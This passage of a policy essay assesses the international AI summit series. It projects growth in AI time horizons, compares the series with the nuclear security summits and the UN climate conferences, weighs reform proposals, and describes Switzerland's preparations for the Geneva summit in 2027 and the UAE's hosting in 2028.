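| Paris to New Delhi | 12.2 | 8.3 times | 3.3 times |
| New Delhi to Geneva | 16.1 | 16 times | 4.9 times |

In the month of the New Delhi summit, Anthropic released a model with a time horizon of about 12 hours. If time horizons grew 16-fold by the Geneva summit, the best systems would reach about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks. If they grew 4.9-fold, the best systems would reach about 60 hours, or one and a half working weeks. Either way, ministers in Geneva would be discussing quite different systems from those discussed in New Delhi.

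These projections are very uncertain. METR's tasks mostly involve software, with results that a computer can check, so they are little guide to how well models can do laboratory work or persuade people. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, and both projections are far above that limit. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days, which would imply about a 45-fold increase by Geneva. Also, a model that can do tasks 16 times as long is not 16 times as dangerous. The calculation mainly shows that a warning about particular models will soon be out of date, while one about particular abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, can stay relevant from one summit to the next.

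Other events around the time of a summit also affect whether a warning gets through. On 22 May 2024, while ministers were meeting in Seoul, Rishi Sunak called the election that removed him from office, which gave the British press a much bigger story. France is due to elect a president in April 2027, two months before the Geneva summit, and Macron cannot stand again. A product release can also change the mood, as DeepSeek's did before the Paris summit. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggests that China sent a smaller and quieter delegation to New Delhi partly because the meeting coincided with the Chinese New Year.

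Holding the Geneva summit in June could give officials time to use the International AI Safety Report, whose last two editions came out too late to affect the texts of the Paris and New Delhi summits. If the next edition also appears around the beginning of February, that will leave more than four months before the summit. But the UN's scientific panel published its first report on 1 July, so a second report a year later would come out just after the meeting.

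### Nuclear security and climate change

President Barack Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits in 2010 to keep terrorists from obtaining material for a nuclear bomb. The UN climate conferences began in 1995, under a convention that governments had adopted three years earlier.

| | Nuclear Security Summits | UN climate conferences | AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Four, 2010–2016, about two years apart | Almost every year since 1995 | Four since 2023, at growing intervals |
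| Governments | 47 at the first, more than 50 later | Nearly all; the convention has 198 parties | About 30 at Bletchley, about 90 signatories in New Delhi |
| Subject | Securing nuclear material | Climate change | Changes with the host |
| Permanent secretariat | No | Yes, in Bonn | No |
| Unit of progress | Kilograms of material | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | None agreed |

Leaders at the nuclear summits agreed a general communiqué by consensus, but they also brought specific promises from their own countries, which diplomats called "house gifts". Groups of willing governments made joint promises, known as "gift baskets". In 2010, Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium, and the last of it left the country in March 2012, days before the next summit. At the final summit in 2016, Obama said that governments had removed or secured all the highly enriched uranium and plutonium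 at more than 50 facilities in 30 countries. This was more than 3.8 tons, enough for over 150 weapons.

AI summits could copy this method. A government might promise to open a testing centre or pass a law on reporting incidents before the next meeting, where its leader would have to show the result or explain the failure. Companies made this kind of promise in Seoul when they agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit.

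The comparison fails in several respects. Shipping uranium out of a country removes the danger there, but a company that withholds an AI model does not remove the danger, because a rival may build a similar one within months. The uranium was also mostly of little value to the governments that gave it up, and the United States often helped pay for its removal, whereas the most capable AI models are extremely valuable to their owners. Two years between meetings was acceptable because uranium does not improve. Even this narrow series had large gaps, since leaders left out military stocks, which were more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable material, and Russia did not attend in 2016.

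Climate conferences have a permanent office, nearly universal membership and a subject that no host can remove, all of which the AI summits lack. Small island states can raise the threat to their existence every year, whichever country presides. The process has also continued despite American withdrawals from agreements made under it. But the parties decide by consensus, and they did not call for a transition away from fossil fuels until their 28th conference, in 2023. By then the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from those fuels were more than 50% higher than in 1995, the year of the first conference.

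That record shows that a permanent, universal forum can repeat a warning for decades without quick action, though emissions might have risen faster without the conferences. AI might be easier to deal with in one respect, because a few companies develop the most capable models, while almost everybody burns fuel. But climate negotiators have an agreed unit of measurement, and the greenhouse effect does not change between meetings.

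### Proposals for reform

Velasco and colleagues want to split the summits into two tracks. In the safety track, governments with significant AI capabilities and leading companies would negotiate about advanced AI. In the other, a wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public, on an agenda set by the host. Political declarations would come mainly from the safety track, so a host interested in investment could no longer crowd out discussion of catastrophic risk. In their 2026 update, they renewed the proposal and argued that wider public engagement should not take away from sustained work on frontier AI.

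The main objection is that such a plan creates two classes of country. The memo suggests 15 countries and the EU as members of the safety track, with no African or Latin American government among them. The members would choose hosts from among themselves, so Switzerland, which is not on the list, could not have hosted the next summit. Two of the memo's authors worked for Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would gain a place or observer status, although not every author endorsed every recommendation. A separate track would also not solve the problem of consensus, because the United States, China, France and India are all on the list and any of them could still refuse a sentence about loss of control.

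For continuity, the memo recommends a small permanent team working alongside each host's own staff, with past, present and future hosts planning together. Governments would hold a summit every year, with a technical meeting in between to check progress and discuss the latest science. Deciding where to put the team is difficult. The OECD has the staff, but China is not a member, and any government that housed the office might influence it. A fully independent secretariat would need money and a long negotiation. Presidents and prime ministers may also lose interest in a summit they cannot shape. A small team still seems worthwhile, if only to publish a list of promises and their due dates, though it could not make governments keep them.

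Groups of willing states can move faster than either of these reforms allows, as the two calls of late 2026 showed, but they do not include the leading AI powers. Britain hopes to reach those powers through the G20, which it chairs in 2027 and which includes both the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and wants to advance international standards at the G20, Libnanews reported. But the G20 also works by consensus, so either of these two very reluctant members could block an agreement.

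Others would rather move the work to the United Nations. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*. Before the meeting, DFRLab described it as a deliberately open platform with a clear mandate to make AI governance more coherent and inclusive. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed six products, the first being a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. The centre thought this would take several years and at least two dialogues, and warned against two days of "scripted national statements".

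Summit reformers often overlook one advantage of the UN, which is that its General Assembly can decide by majority vote, so a single government cannot remove a sentence. The Assembly appointed the scientific panel this way, over American opposition. However, a majority vote cannot make the United States supervise its own companies, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found that the two leading AI powers were moving further apart that summer. A process that takes several years is also poorly suited to a technology whose measured abilities double several times in that period.

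### Geneva in June 2027

In August 2026, Switzerland's cabinet, the Federal Council, chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities for the 2027 Geneva summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The first is the use of AI for innovation, prosperity and social progress, and the second is the conditions for developing and using AI reliably and responsibly. The second is broad enough to cover both loss of control and labels telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, had told the UN dialogue in July that people must recognise AI's threats, and he named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions.

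Swiss politicians have already disagreed over the agenda. At the beginning of October, members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the lower house, asked the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit and aim for results that others can verify. They said in Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* that being a good host was not enough. Rösti wanted to present Switzerland as a place for research and innovation and keep regulation minimal, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. French officials had similar aims in 2025.

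In November the government moved towards its critics. According to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026), on the 13th it opposed a first motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared the concern. Six days later it said it was ready to accept the cross-party motions. According to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, these would instruct it to work in Geneva for internationally agreed minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable models, and to support an international network for shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification.

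The government gave no reason for accepting them. It may have found a duty to work towards standards easier to accept than a demand for rules. Gerhard Andrey, a Green politician who sponsored the cross-party initiative, wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that after some hesitation the government had become keen on the subject and was now speaking about it more ambitiously, though he has an interest in describing his initiative as a success. A motion binds the government only if both houses adopt it, and the National Council has yet to vote. If it does adopt the motion, Switzerland would still have to persuade the other governments.

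Andrey wants Geneva to become for AI what Basel is for banking, the place where countries negotiate rules for institutions whose failure would endanger everyone. A small country like Switzerland suits this role because it has fewer frontier AI companies to protect than the United States. Velasco and colleagues also recommended neutral venues because the major AI powers are more likely to attend. But neutral hosts might be tempted to avoid a subject on which those powers disagree.

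The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti to direct the preparations. She is a particle physicist who led CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She will help shape the summit's themes, recruit senior participants and encourage resulting initiatives, according to PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027*. Her experience running a laboratory funded by many governments could help her explain disputed science to ministers. But she represents the Swiss government for this one summit, so her appointment does not give the series a permanent organiser.

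The Swiss rule on sponsors also bars them from influencing the summit's strategy and political results. The rule addresses only part of a real worry about the earlier summits. A company can influence a government that wants it to open a research centre without sponsoring anything, and the rule does not mention speaking slots or events outside the official agenda.

Switzerland will mainly invite ministers responsible for AI, not heads of government. Judging by Seoul, ministers may well agree on something more precise, but with less media coverage. The summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre, back to back with AI for Good, a large annual UN event that shows practical uses of the technology, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Delegates from poorer countries could attend both in one trip. But journalists will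 be able to cover the robots on display instead of the negotiations, and the New Delhi exhibition suggests that many will prefer to.

Rösti also wants the summit to create stable and effective processes for international dialogue, which might give supporters of a secretariat a chance to propose one. To communicate the warning itself, the Swiss could follow the nuclear summits by negotiating a broad declaration for everyone and offering a separate text on extreme risks for willing governments and companies to sign. The separate text would include dates for what each signatory will do. Some governments would then sign only the broad declaration, but they could not weaken the text on extreme risks.

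### The United Arab Emirates in 2028

The United Arab Emirates will take over from Switzerland as host in 2028. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and Velasco and colleagues included it in the safety track they suggested. It is also a large investor in AI. G42, one of its two signatories of the Seoul commitments, has published a safety framework.

These interests could make the Emirates another host that prefers to talk about growth, but its record of hosting climate talks makes that less certain. It hosted the 2023 conference in Dubai and put the head of its state oil company in charge. Many campaigners expected him to protect the oil industry, yet the conference produced the first call for a transition away from fossil fuels. He had inherited a permanent process in which dozens of governments had been demanding such language for years. The host of an AI summit inherits no agenda unless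 previous hosts create one, so what the Swiss settle in Geneva may affect the 2028 summit more than their own in 2027.

If the United Arab Emirates holds its summit in June 2028, 28 months will have passed since the New Delhi summit. Over that period, the time horizon of the best AI systems would grow 16-fold if it doubled every seven months, and 128-fold if it doubled every four.
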